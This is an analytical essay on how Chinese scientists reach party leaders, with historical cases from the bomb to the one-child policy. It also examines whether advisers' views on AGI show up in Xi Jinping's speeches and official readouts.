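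Before a report reaches a leader, editors and the leader's secretaries must choose it from a huge supply. They have good reason to prefer reports of a factory explosion or a bank failure to warnings about a danger that may be years away. Universities and think tanks also reward scholars whose reports receive a *pishi*, with money or credit towards promotion, which encourages them to write about what leaders already care about. In a year when Xi is talking about chips, for example, a scholar who wants a *pishi* on AI would do better to write about chips.

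No internal report on AGI by the scientists discussed here is public, nor is any leader's instruction in response to one. We can infer little from this, because successful reports also stay secret. When an institute boasts that a leader has commented on its work, it normally leaves out both the work's argument and the leader's comment.

#### Committees and commissions

Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, was the first head of the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee. Its members work with officials who decide which research to fund, so a minority opinion on the route to AGI can influence funding even if most members reject it. For example, a few members could win money for brain-inspired AI without persuading anyone that language models will fail.

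Scientists have more difficulty getting a warning through a committee, because members usually have to agree on one text. The smaller governance committee's 2019 text contains only a vague clause about more advanced AI, although Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi were both members. The larger advisory committee has published no comparable text, so the two can't be compared directly.

In March 2023 the party put science policy under a new Central Science and Technology Commission. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which lost several duties in the same reform, acts as the commission's office. The reform also had a national science advisory committee report to the commission and placed the national committee on research ethics under it. Advice that once went to a ministry can now go to a party body that outranks every ministry. This advice is also harder to trace, because the commission publishes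 almost nothing about its meetings and no full list of its advisers seems to be public.

Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, heads the commission. He trained as a metals engineer and was running the General Office when Gao gave his lecture in October 2018. As a Politburo member, he would normally have attended the sessions with Gao, Zheng and Yu. He also took part in the premier's session with Zhou Bowen and Xi's symposium with Qiao Yu. He has probably had more contact with AI scientists than most leaders, so he would be a sensible choice for a scientist who wanted to persuade one member of the inner circle that AGI was near or dangerous.

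#### Ministry institutes

Ministries get much of their advice from their own research institutes, and the most important of these for AI is CAICT. A ministry asks a question, the institute's staff gather figures and draft an answer, and officials may use parts of it in a policy. The same institute later helps write standards and assess whether the policy worked. Over several years, this work can affect government more than any lecture.

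The institute is a poor channel for unusual beliefs because it sits under the industry ministry and mainly answers questions about industry. Yu's published work on agents and falling prices fits that role. The staff may privately hold other opinions, as Wei Kai's signature on the 2025 Shanghai statement suggests. If the ministry asked about loss of control, it would find someone at the institute who had thought about it.

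#### Symposiums and private conversations

At a symposium, a leader invites several experts or executives to speak on a subject and then responds. Speakers usually prepare a text in advance, which the leader's staff can read, but a large team doesn't have to agree on every sentence. The leader can also invite less conventional speakers. On 20 January 2025, Premier Li Qiang held a symposium on his draft report to the coming session of the legislature. One speaker was Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who has said publicly that his company's goal is AGI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. The official account of the symposium named Liang but didn't describe his remarks.

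Xi's symposium on basic research in April 2026 shows the limits of the format. Eight people spoke before Xi and the subject was all of basic science, so Qiao Yu probably had only a few minutes to talk about AI. The speech that officials and party members then had to study was Xi's, as after a Politburo session. A school of the Beijing Institute of Technology put the report on it first in its reading pack for May, 前沿交叉科学院党委's *2026年5月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026).

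A private conversation removes nearly all of these filters. The leader can ask what the expert thinks, follow up on a vague answer and hear the argument in the expert's own words. Hu's talk with Qin after the 2004 lecture is a documented example. Such talks may be the main benefit of giving a lecture, but they are also the hardest channel to study because they usually become known only if the expert mentions them afterwards.

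Leaders sometimes give an adviser a job. Lu notes that several lecturers rose to senior posts, but doubts that any did so because of one lecture alone. Wan Gang, an automotive engineer, lectured on science strategy in December 2004, became science minister in 2007, and still held the post when the government adopted its AI plan in 2017. Chen Jining, an environmental scientist and former president of Tsinghua, spoke at a session in May 2017, when he was a deputy mayor of Beijing, and now sits on the Politburo. None of the scientists who have lectured the Politburo on AI has made a similar move.

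## When Chinese scientists changed leaders' minds: four historical cases

On 15 January 1955 a physicist and a geologist explained atomic energy to Mao Zedong and most of China's other leaders, and Mao ended the meeting by saying it was time to start a nuclear programme. Zhu Songchun had that programme in mind when he asked for a "two bombs, one satellite" effort on AGI. Writers on Chinese politics also credit or blame scientists for three later episodes: Mao's belief in impossible harvests in 1958, the one-child policy of 1980, and the 863 high-technology programme of 1986. In all four cases, the leader already wanted something close to what the scientists offered. The scientists mainly changed his choice of method and his confidence that it would work.

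### The bomb and the missile

Mao called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but he took it seriously. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) explains the phrase partly as an attempt to stop American weapons from frightening his followers. The head of the party's secret service was soon recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. In April 1949, six months before the People's Republic was founded, the party gave the physicist Qian Sanqiang $50,000 to buy nuclear equipment on a trip to Paris, according to *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang, 2010).

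By late 1954 Mao had more urgent reasons to want a bomb. In 1953 President Eisenhower had threatened to use nuclear weapons to end the Korean War, and he made the threat again in 1954 after Mao shelled islands controlled by the rival government on Taiwan. In October Mao asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to help China build a bomb. Khrushchev replied that China had neither the industry nor the money and should rely on Soviet protection. Two weeks later Mao complained to defence officials that imperialists bullied China because they thought it was weak.

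Zhou Enlai, the premier, met Qian and the geologist Li Siguang on 14 January 1955 to plan the next day's briefing. At the briefing, the two scientists showed the leaders uranium from a newly discovered mine in southern China. Qian also brought a detector that his wife, the physicist He Zehui, had built, according to Huanqiu. Mao said that China had uranium, some trained people and the beginnings of research, but that the leaders had neglected the matter because of other business. In Wang's translation, he concluded, "Now it's the time to go at it."

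Mao had asked Khrushchev for help three months before the briefing, and the leaders had already had lessons on the subject. Both facts count against the Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Celebrates 50 Years of Nuclear Achievements*, which suggests that excitement about the uranium led Mao to decide. In his *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting* (1955), given to the State Council on 31 January, Zhou said that Li and Qian had come to explain the subject several times, but the leaders could still only recognise the terms in the documents. When Zhou asked the minister for higher education whether he understood atomic energy, the minister said no, and Zhou told him to attend lectures.

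Zhou also reported that Li and Qian thought China could catch up, especially with Soviet help. This was probably their main contribution, because Mao wanted a bomb and they gave him reason to believe China could make one. The Soviet Union formally offered help with peaceful nuclear energy two days after the briefing, and Shen and Xia argue that Mao meant to use the help for weapons from the start.

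The scientists seem to have been much less successful at conveying how dangerous the bomb was, if they tried. In the same speech, Zhou said that a foreign ambassador had warned Mao the previous Friday that a few hydrogen bombs could nearly wipe out China. Mao answered that at worst a bomb would blow a hole through the earth, and that the hole would come out in the United States. Mao may have been trying to look unafraid in front of a foreigner, but Zhou repeated the remark to his own ministers as an example of not giving in to fear.

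The evidence for this case is fairly good. Zhou's speech dates from the same month, although Wang takes Mao's closing words from a later account by Qian, who had a stake in the story. Historians also broadly agree on the role of the foreign threat. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, gives the crisis over Taiwan "central importance" in Mao's decisions. So does The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*, which relies mainly on the standard English history, *China Builds the Bomb* by Lewis and Xue (1988).

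Qian Xuesen had more influence than Qian Sanqiang (no close relation) over what China built. He was an aerodynamicist who had advised the US Air Force before the American government detained him as a suspected Communist. He returned to China in 1955. A chronology in Science and Technology Daily (2015) records that in late December he proposed missiles to the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, and to Chen Yi, who was about to take charge of science planning.

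Some planners wanted to put aircraft first. According to Wang (2015), in *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*, Qian argued that missiles would be quicker and easier to make, and won the debate. A missile flies only once, so it doesn't need the durable materials that an aircraft's engine and frame need to withstand years of use. This was a strong argument for a country short of good alloys, and it depended on knowledge that the leaders didn't have.

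On 17 February 1956 Qian sent Zhou a plan for a defence aviation industry, with a list of the experts it needed. In March Zhou chaired a meeting that set up a commission to run it, and in May Deng Xiaoping chaired the meeting that gave final approval. On 8 October the government opened a missile research academy with Qian as its head.

This is the clearest case here of a scientist changing a decision, because the leaders had a real alternative, although they still chose the aim themselves. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo that China needed more aircraft and artillery, and the atomic bomb too, if it didn't want others to bully it. In the same speech, *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting* (1956), he proposed to pay for this by cutting military and administrative spending from 30% of the budget to about 20% and building more factories first.

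Qian's later fame makes his role harder to judge. The main English biography, Iris Chang's *Thread of the Silkworm*, came out in mainland China in 2011 without its last chapter. Wang and Hua Xinmin compared the two versions and found that the early chapters were nearly complete, but the cuts became heavier as the book approached Qian's years in China, when he was advising the leadership.

### Sunlight and grain

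By June 1958 Mao had launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and multiply its harvests within a few years. Local officials competed to report record crops. On 8 June, Suiping county in Henan province announced a wheat harvest of 2,105 *jin* per *mu*, and four days later it announced 3,530. A *jin* is half a kilogram and a *mu* is a fifteenth of a hectare, so the second figure is about 26 tonnes per hectare, compared with today's world record of about 18.

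On 16 June Qian Xuesen published a short newspaper article on how much grain a field could produce. According to its main calculation, as quoted by Huanqiu, if plants could use 30% of the sunlight that falls on a *mu* in a year, and a fifth of what they made with it was edible, the yield would be more than 20 times the 2,000 or so *jin* that farms were already claiming.

In another article, Qian worked it out more carefully. He calculated that a year's sunlight on one *mu* could make 940,000 *jin* of carbohydrate if plants wasted none of it. He assumed that plants could use at most a sixth of the light and that half of the resulting plant would be grain. Then he took off a quarter for cloudy days and a third for the cold months:

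940,000 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 3/4 × 2/3 ≈ 39,000 *jin*

That is about 290 tonnes per hectare. Plant biologists now put the theoretical limit for wheat and rice at under 5% of the sunlight, not a sixth, and real crops achieve much less. The starting figure also implies more than twice the sunlight that reaches the ground in central China. The reductions are sensible in themselves, but they make the answer look more cautious than it is. Qian, an expert on flight, had worked from what physics seemed to allow and hadn't checked the biology.

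Whether the article swayed Mao is disputed. Li Rui, who had been one of Mao's secretaries, recalled asking him how someone who grew up on a farm could believe such harvests. According to Li, Mao said that he had read Qian's article and trusted the scientist. Li knew Mao well, but Mao had purged him in 1959, and the account is Li's memory of a private conversation, published decades later.

Qian shouldn't get too much of the blame for the fantasy about harvests. He can't have started it, because the Leap had begun months before the article appeared, and by then Mao had already attacked Zhou for being too cautious and Suiping county had announced both of its records. Some of Qian's defenders add that a journalist wrote the newspaper version, though the longer article makes the same argument in more detail. Qian may well have made it easier for Mao to dismiss his own doubts.

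He also had few people to contradict him, because any agronomist who knew in 1958 that Qian was wrong had good reason to keep quiet. Mao had invited intellectuals to criticise the party, which then purged 167 scientists in the Chinese Academy of Sciences alone in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, including 11 members of the academy's highest scientific body.

Qian may have followed Mao's thinking as much as he influenced it. Lü Chengdong (2014), of the Qian Xuesen Library in Shanghai, found from Qian's manuscripts that Qian began studying Mao's thought systematically after returning to China in 1955 and developed Mao's idea of a "technological revolution". If Mao took confidence from the article, he was partly reading his own optimism, repeated by a famous physicist.

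Time reported that the government claimed a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tons, about double that of 1957, while cutting rations in the cities. Officials later reduced the figure to 200 million. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people.

### Missile science and the one-child policy

Song Jian was a missile scientist with a doctorate from Moscow. His field was control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), which reprints part of a review in *Science*, describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, whose backing helped him rise. According to Salvo's *China Bound*, he met two Dutch population theorists in 1978 and began to build a model of China's population.

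Deng Xiaoping already wanted slower population growth. In the 1970s, a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children had cut the average number of children per woman from nearly six to under three. The leaders were deciding how much further to go.

The basic model is simple. Let *N*(*a*, *t*) be the number of people aged *a* in year *t*, and *s*(*a*) the share of them who live another year. Then:

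*N*(*a* + 1, *t* + 1) = *s*(*a*) × *N*(*a*, *t*)

Births depend on the number of women of each age, *W*(*a*, *t*), on the share *h*(*a*) of a woman's children that she has at that age, and on the average number of children per woman, *f*:

births in year *t* = *f* × Σ *h*(*a*) *W*(*a*, *t*)

Given a starting population, a computer can repeat these two steps for any number of years. Song treated *f* as the control, much as an engineer treats the fins that steer a missile. His team projected China's population over a century at different values of *f*. They calculated that the population would pass four billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each.

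The arithmetic is sound, but small errors in the fertility rate become large over a century. About 2.1 children per woman keep a population stable, so at *f* children per woman, each generation is roughly *f*/2.1 times as large as the last. Over four generations, or about 100 years, three children per woman would multiply the size of a generation by 4.2, while 2.3 would multiply it by only 1.4. A planner who thought the rate was 3 when it was 2.3 would forecast a generation nearly three times too large. At one child per woman, the size of a generation would fall to about a twentieth over the same period, which should have worried anyone who took century-long forecasts seriously.

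The projections also assumed that the birth rate would stay where the planner set it. Birth rates usually fall as people become richer and better educated, and China's had been falling fast for a decade. Unlike missiles, people can also resist control, for example by hiding births. The model could not measure how a strict limit would affect the people living under it.

Song also calculated an ideal population for China, which Wikipedia Deep Dive's *One-child policy* puts at 700 million. China then had about 980 million people. Such a target depends on how well people should live and how much food and water technology can supply, so no equation can produce it alone.

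#### How much did Song decide?

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has made the fullest case for Song's influence. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) traces the policy's main ideas to Western science rather than to Communist doctrine. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that Song boldly and arbitrarily modified work by the Club of Rome, a group that had warned of global collapse, and persuaded the leaders that one child for nearly everyone was the only solution. The publisher's summary of her book *Just One Child* says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking.

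Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that the same formulas were used for missiles and people, with different inputs, and that China had no reliable population data at the time. Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the plan, argued at important meetings that rural families would find having only one child unthinkable, but Song won. Greenhalgh attributes his win largely to status. She says Mao had ruined the social sciences, while the state had protected its weapons scientists, who had computers, foreign contacts and the prestige of having built the bomb. According to Wang, Zhou put several hundred scientists and engineers under armed protection in 1968, after a mob beat the metallurgist Yao Tongbin to death.

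Some scholars think Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit, and that he supplied a scientific argument for a policy the leaders were already choosing. They note that in June 1979 Chen Yun, one of the most powerful men in the party, was already saying that the state should allow couples only one child. Some provinces were already rewarding couples who stopped at one. Song's projections reached the newspapers early in 1980, and the party's open letter asking couples to have one child came that September.

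Greenhalgh's own work is consistent with part of this criticism. She writes that "scientific decision-making" broke a political logjam, which implies that some leaders already wanted to act. Most plausibly, Song helped turn strong encouragement into a rule for almost everyone and made it harder for the policy's opponents to be heard. Saying that the country adopted the policy on Song's recommendation is an oversimplification, despite Law & Liberty's claim that it is not, because the recommendation depended on leaders who were looking for a reason to act.

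The evidence about Song's work is good, and Greenhalgh interviewed many insiders over two decades. There is much less evidence about what the leaders privately thought before and after they saw the projections.

### A letter to Deng

In March 1986 four scientists, all veterans of the weapons and space programmes, wrote to Deng to propose that China invest in strategically important technology. The 863 programme is named after the year and month of their letter. Wang Daheng worked on optics, Yang Jiachi on automatic control and Chen Fangyun on radio electronics. Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist, had been useful to the state since 1952, when the academy sent him to the Korean front to find out whether the Americans had fired atomic shells. He tested shell fragments with a Geiger counter and found no extra radioactivity.

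The scientists were worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. China might never need such a shield, but the research could put the United States far ahead in lasers, computers and space. China Daily describes an earlier symposium in Hebei province where Chinese specialists discussed Star Wars and China's future in space. Ren Xinmin, a leading rocket scientist, told the symposium that China must have its own crewed space programme and space station.

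The letter bypassed the bureaucracy, reportedly reaching Deng through his son-in-law, who worked for the academy. Wikipedia's *863 Program* dates it to 3 March. In a note on 5 March, Deng called the proposal very important and told other leaders to have experts discuss it and to decide quickly, a more cautious response than the approval Wikipedia describes. Many experts then spent months choosing the fields and projects.

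Deng needed little persuading that technology mattered. In 1985 the party had ordered a reform of Chinese science, and Premier Zhao Ziyang explained in Beijing Review (1985) that the aim was to apply research to economic development. But that policy pushed laboratories towards work that factories could use soon, while the four scientists wanted money for research that might take 15 years to produce results. They certainly changed the timing, and probably also the balance between short-term and long-term research.

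*National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credits the scientists with the proposal and Deng's "strategic vision" with the decision. The state has good reason to like this story of patriotic experts advising a wise leader. But the letter and Deng's note are real, so the evidence that the scientists prompted the decision is stronger here than in 1958 or 1980. Evan Feigenbaum's history *China's Techno-Warriors* links the programme to the ideas and networks of the people who had built the bomb. The programme later funded much of China's early work on AI, and Zheng Nanning became one of its chief scientists.

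### Conditions for influence

The table separates the bomb from the missiles, because different scientists made each case.

| Decision | Access | Prestige | Fit with what the leader wanted | Foreign threat | Rival experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bomb, 1955 | Briefing for Mao after several talks with leaders | High | Very close | American nuclear threats | Few in China; Khrushchev advised against it |
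| Missiles, 1956 | Meetings with senior ministers, proposal to Zhou | Very high | Close on the aim, open on the method | American nuclear threats | Supporters of aircraft |
| Crop yields, 1958 | Newspaper article | Very high | Very close | Weak | Afraid to speak |
| One child, about 1980 | Meetings with officials, reports, newspapers | High | Close on the aim, open on how strict to be | None, though leaders feared falling behind | Present but much weaker |
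| 863 programme, 1986 | Personal letter to Deng | Very high | Close | Star Wars | Few objected to the aim |

Direct access to leaders helped but wasn't necessary, since Qian may have influenced Mao through a newspaper. A foreign threat made a proposal urgent but wasn't essential. Prestige mattered in every case, though it didn't have to come from the relevant field. Qian had no standing as an agronomist, and Song had none as a demographer, but both could turn a messy subject into a calculation that non-specialists found hard to dispute.

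Rival experts are the most useful protection against a bad idea, but only if they can argue on equal terms. The supporters of aircraft could answer Qian with engineering arguments, and he still won, apparently on the merits. Liang could object to Song's plan, but he had no computer and no record of building weapons. In 1958 the people who knew most about wheat were too frightened to speak.

Only prestige and fit with the leader's wishes were strong in every case. Because the cases are all successes, they can't prove that these two conditions were decisive. If 100 famous scientists write to a leader and five get what they want, a historian who studies only those five could wrongly conclude that fame always works.

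### Advice that leaders ignored

Advice that leaders rejected is harder to find because it is rarely commemorated. One case closely resembles Song's. In 1957 the economist Ma Yinchu, president of Peking University, argued that China should limit births. He had published widely and could speak to Mao in person, and Mao at first seemed sympathetic. Then Mao decided that a large population was a strength. Ma's critics attacked him for years, and he lost his post in 1960. Twenty years later Song took a much more extreme position on the same subject and succeeded, with a leader who already agreed that population growth was a problem.

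The hydrologist Huang Wanli warned in 1957 that a planned dam at Sanmenxia, on the Yellow River, would fill with silt. Soviet engineers had designed the dam, and China's leaders wanted it. Huang failed to persuade the leaders, and the party branded him a rightist that year. The dam began to fill with silt soon after it opened, as he had predicted, and engineers had to rebuild it.

Chinese scientists could also lose influence to foreign experts. According to Wang, a saying in the party in the early 1950s was to rely on workers for production and on Soviet experts for technology. The Politburo discussed a Soviet adviser's proposal for planning Chinese science in April 1955, two months before China's own leading scientists publicly asked for a national plan. The government came to depend on Chinese physicists only as Soviet help ran out. After Moscow withdrew its advisers in 1960, the government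 moved several of its best physicists, including Wang Ganchang, into the bomb project full time.

Even in 1956, the best year for scientists under Mao, they got only part of what they asked for. Some wanted the 12-year science plan to cover every field and "lay a solid foundation", because they feared that a rush for weapons would leave too little for basic research. Officials without scientific training rejected that wording as too diffuse. Zhou then agreed to add a separate task on basic theory, which was easier for the leaders to grant than a change in priorities.

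The career of Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the weapons programmes, shows how easily influence could disappear. He persuaded Mao to keep the bomb and missile projects going during the famine by promising a deterrent and better conventional weapons. In a party policy he drafted, he also told officials to trust scientists. During the Cultural Revolution, radicals attacked him for his "blind trust" in experts, and he had to write two self-criticisms.

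These failures strengthen the case that fit matters most. Ma and Huang had expertise, and Ma also had access and fame, but both told leaders something they didn't want to hear. The successful scientists also offered the state more power over foreign enemies, nature or its own population. None of them convinced a leader that a technology he wanted was so dangerous that he should slow it down or give it up. These few examples can't show that this is impossible, but the history contains no precedent for it.

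### What is different now

In 1955, China's leaders had very few people to ask about the bomb. The country had one institute for nuclear physics, with 90 scientific staff at the end of 1954, and Zhou thought the programme needed at least 300 to 500 specialists. China now has many thousands of AI researchers, and the eminent ones disagree about language models and the dangers of AI. Leaders can also see chatbots in ordinary use, so no adviser controls what they know the way Qian Sanqiang did when he brought his detector to the briefing.

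Having more experts makes it easier to catch a mistake like Qian Xuesen's, but it also lets a leader pick one who will give the answer the leader wants. If only five of 50 prominent scientists held a particular view of AGI, a leader who shared it could still find respectable advisers who agreed.

The bureaucracy between scientists and leaders is also much larger now. Deng answered a letter in two days, while preparing a Politburo lecture usually takes months and several rounds of checking. Reviewers might have questioned Song's data or asked a botanist about photosynthesis, but they would probably also have toned down a bold warning that was right. Scientists with personal connections can still bypass this process, as four did in 1986, but outsiders rarely learn of it at the time.

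Xi Jinping is more dominant than Deng was in 1986, when other party elders could block Deng and a premier and a general secretary ran much of the government. A scientist who convinced Xi could therefore change policy quickly, but one who failed would have no other powerful elder to turn to, as they could have under Deng. Mao in 1958 was at least as dominant as Xi is now, and far more dangerous to contradict. Xi hasn't purged scientists on anything like Mao's scale, but an expert who thinks Xi is wrong still has more to lose by saying so than one who agrees with him.

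## Do the advisers' beliefs reach the leaders? The evidence on AI

Xi Jinping's remarks after hearing Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning and Yu Xiaohui lecture don't clearly include any of the ideas that set them apart from other scientists. Most of his remarks repeat older party and government documents. The Politburo made its only known statement on general AI in April 2023, four and a half years after its previous known lecture on AI. Advisers have probably had more effect on the words officials use for risk, apparently mainly through committees and technical documents.

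### Three accounts of what a lecture does

Lectures may tell leaders things they don't know. Nobody on the Politburo made a career in AI research, and a team of specialists spends months preparing each lecture, which suggests the lectures are more than ceremony. Xi presents learning as their purpose. In his January 2026 speech to the Politburo, he said leaders should not approach new fields like blind men feeling an elephant, and he told officials to study frontier science. If lectures inform leaders, new ideas should appear in official language soon after each one, and those ideas should differ between, for example, a lecture by Zheng and one by Gao.

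A more sceptical view is that leaders use the lectures to announce and legitimise decisions they have already made. Xi's staff probably write most of his speech before the session, and officials across China then study the speech but never see the lecture. Having a respected scientist speak makes the policy look well founded and ensures that everyone in the room hears the same case for it. If so, readouts should repeat earlier plans and speeches, and changing the lecturer should make little difference.

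On the selection account, officials choose lecturers who already agree with their policy. China has so many eminent scientists that officials can find one to support almost any reasonable policy. If this account is right, we would expect a lecturer's published views to match the policy before the lecture, and officials to rarely invite scientists who disagree with it. Lecturers and leaders would then agree even if the lectures had no effect.

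All three accounts could be partly true of the same session. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session, thinks that experts use the sessions to inform leaders and that Xi uses them to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. A provincial party secretary might learn a lot about AI from a lecture that tells Xi almost nothing new.

The best evidence of influence would be an idea specific to one lecturer that was missing from official texts before the lecture and appeared in them soon afterwards. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because scientists also take ideas from leaders. Gao wrote his 2025 newspaper article to explain Xi's remarks on AI, so the two agree partly because Gao was following Xi.

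### Looking for the lecturers in the readouts

Before Gao's lecture in October 2018, Xi already had most of the material he used in his remarks afterwards. In those remarks, he listed five features of the new AI: deep learning, the merging of fields, human–machine cooperation, collective intelligence and autonomous operation. The State Council's 2017 AI plan lists the same five in the same order. Xi also called for Chinese control of core technologies and for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable", in DigiChina's translation. He had raised AI's problems for law, safety, jobs, ethics and government in a letter to a conference in September 2018, according to Xinhua's July 2026 review of his guidance on AI.

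Gao specialises in video, which fits the readout's lines on smart cities and public security, but the 2017 plan already covered both. The comparison of AI to the lead goose of a flock is more likely to reflect his influence, because it isn't in the plan. Gao used the comparison in 2025, but by then Xi had already used it. It may have come from someone on Gao's drafting team or from one of Xi's speechwriters. Either way, it is about AI's importance and has little to do with what Gao believed about general intelligence.

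The April 2025 readout is the better test because Zheng's idea is easy to recognise. He had argued since 2017 that machines should work with people or borrow from human cognition. CSET's translation of the readout contains nothing about human–machine cooperation, embodied AI or causal reasoning. Xi's call for breakthroughs in "basic theory, methods, and tools" fits Zheng's complaints about weak basic research, but Xi had also called for breakthroughs in theories, methods and tools in 2018.

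Xi's remarks after Zheng's lecture are closer to Gao's article in *People's Daily* two months earlier. Gao had written that China was strong in data and uses for AI but faced challenges in theory, computing and talent. Xi praised China's data and its range of uses for AI, and asked for better chips, coordinated computing infrastructure and more trained people. In the Chinese readout, Xi also admits to weaknesses in basic theory and core technology, in a sentence missing from CSET's English version. Gao may have influenced Xi without being at the lecture, but more likely both men were working from the same party line.

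The 2017 plan made human–machine cooperation a research priority eight years before Zheng lectured to the Politburo, and in the same year that he and his colleagues published their paper on the subject. They may have helped to shape the plan, or both texts may have come out of the same discussions among senior engineers. Either way, an idea close to Zheng's was already official policy when he gave his lecture. That fits the selection account fairly well, although he was eminent enough that the organisers could have chosen him without caring about this idea.

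Yu lectured on future industries in January 2026. His published work is about agents, falling prices and rapid new versions of models, and Xi mentioned none of these afterwards. Xi did say companies should lead and planners should consider how mature each technology is. An industrial policy specialist would agree with both points, but so would most Chinese officials. Xi already considered AI important before the lecture, having called it an "epoch-making technological transformation" ten days earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026).

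The table compares two readouts with three speeches whose full texts are public. The 8 July 2026 speech was to a national science meeting, and the 17 July speech was Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference.

| Idea | October 2018 readout | April 2025 readout | January 2026 speech | 8 July 2026 speech | 17 July 2026 speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core technology in Chinese hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
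| Human–machine cooperation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safe and controllable AI or technology | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large models | No | No | No | No | No |
| AGI or superintelligence | No | No | No | No | No |

Human–machine cooperation, the idea closest to Zheng's, is missing from the speech that followed his lecture but appears in both speeches of July 2026. That makes it hard to argue that the lecture changed how leaders talk. The audience explains some of the other gaps. For example, Xi left self-reliance out of his keynote to foreign guests nine days after stressing it to Chinese scientists.

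### What the summaries leave out

A word missing from a readout is weaker evidence than it seems, because readouts can leave out much of what a leader said. Xinhua's January 2026 readout reduced the most alarming passage of Xi's speech to a vague request that officials "guard against related risks", in CSIS's translation. In the full speech, which the party journal *Qiushi* published months later, Xi names the risks as technology getting out of control, ethical failures and the misuse of data, and asks for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response.

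In the full text, Xi also calls for exploring "diverse technology routes", in Sinocism's translation. The readout mentions only the scientific assessment of routes. Xi was talking about quantum technology, fusion and several other industries at once, so he wasn't taking sides on language models, though Zhu Songchun and other critics of those models would have liked the fuller wording.

English reports of two speeches Xi gave in July also left out remarks about AI's risks. On July 8, he told about 4,300 people, including members of both academies, that AI and other frontier technologies were having an increasingly visible "double-edged sword" effect. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the speech in full, but Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) omits the phrase. Nine days later, Xi ended his keynote by calling for timely measures to prevent loss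 of control. The official English summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits that passage.

Zheng called AI a double-edged sword before Xi did, but this is weak evidence that Xi got the idea from Zheng. The phrase is a cliché in Chinese as in English, and Xi had already applied it to technology in general in a 2016 speech on cybersecurity.

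Xi may have said more about risk in April 2025 than Xinhua reported, since summaries leave out warnings. He may even have mentioned AGI. The three full texts from 2026 are weak evidence that he didn't, because none contains the term, though AI was a major subject of two.

### How analysts read the 2025 session

Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's forum, was struck by how little the leadership's message had changed since 2018 when the technology had changed so much. The readout did not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. She thought the choice of Zheng, an "old-school" specialist in computer vision, reinforced the impression that the Politburo had no special interest in these developments. She added that the readout was only a brief glimpse, and that the leaders' public message might differ from their private thinking.

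Her point about the missing words is stronger than her point about the speaker, because leaders who cared a great deal about AGI might also have chosen Zheng. He is a senior academician who has advised the state for decades, and he expects AGI himself.

An invented example shows how little the choice should count. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that China's leaders are strongly interested in AGI. Suppose also that interested leaders would pick a vision researcher 40% of the time, and uninterested leaders 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after the leaders pick one:

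P(interested | vision researcher) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

The observer's estimate should fall only slightly, from 50% to 44%. If interested leaders would pick such a person only 10% of the time, it should fall to about 17%. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how unusual this choice would be for leaders who cared about AGI. It doesn't seem very unusual, since Gao and Tan Tieniu also worked on images, and many of the Chinese AI researchers old and distinguished enough to lecture the leadership come from that field.

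The same calculation can include AGI's absence from the readout. Suppose interested leaders would leave AGI out 70% of the time, and uninterested leaders 95% of the time. If that choice doesn't depend on whom they pick to brief them, the probability that the leaders are interested falls from 44% to about 37%. The observer should now lean towards Toner's reading but shouldn't be at all confident of it.

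Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took a firmer view in the same forum. She argued that China sees its competition with the United States as one it can win by adopting AI widely, "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". She pointed out that after ChatGPT the government had worked on markets, data and access to computing rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. That record is good evidence about spending, and it agrees with what Sun Ninghui told legislators in 2024.

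The readout is less one-sided than Loke's summary of it. Its headline is an instruction to officials to focus on applications, but when Xi explained how China could win superiority in AI, he began with breakthroughs in basic theory and went on to chips and software. A government that cared only about adoption could leave much of the basic theory to others and copy the results.

Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, an American think tank that works on China, disagreed with people who assume the party would never allow an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence. She thought policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided that it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms. Part of her evidence was Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research, a phrase that AI companies use for leaps in what models can do. Xi, however, was describing a change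 in how scientists work, and Costigan took her more futuristic examples from a newspaper article. Her conclusion has held up better than this evidence, because in his 2026 speeches Xi strongly supports AI but demands human control, which is close to the position she described.

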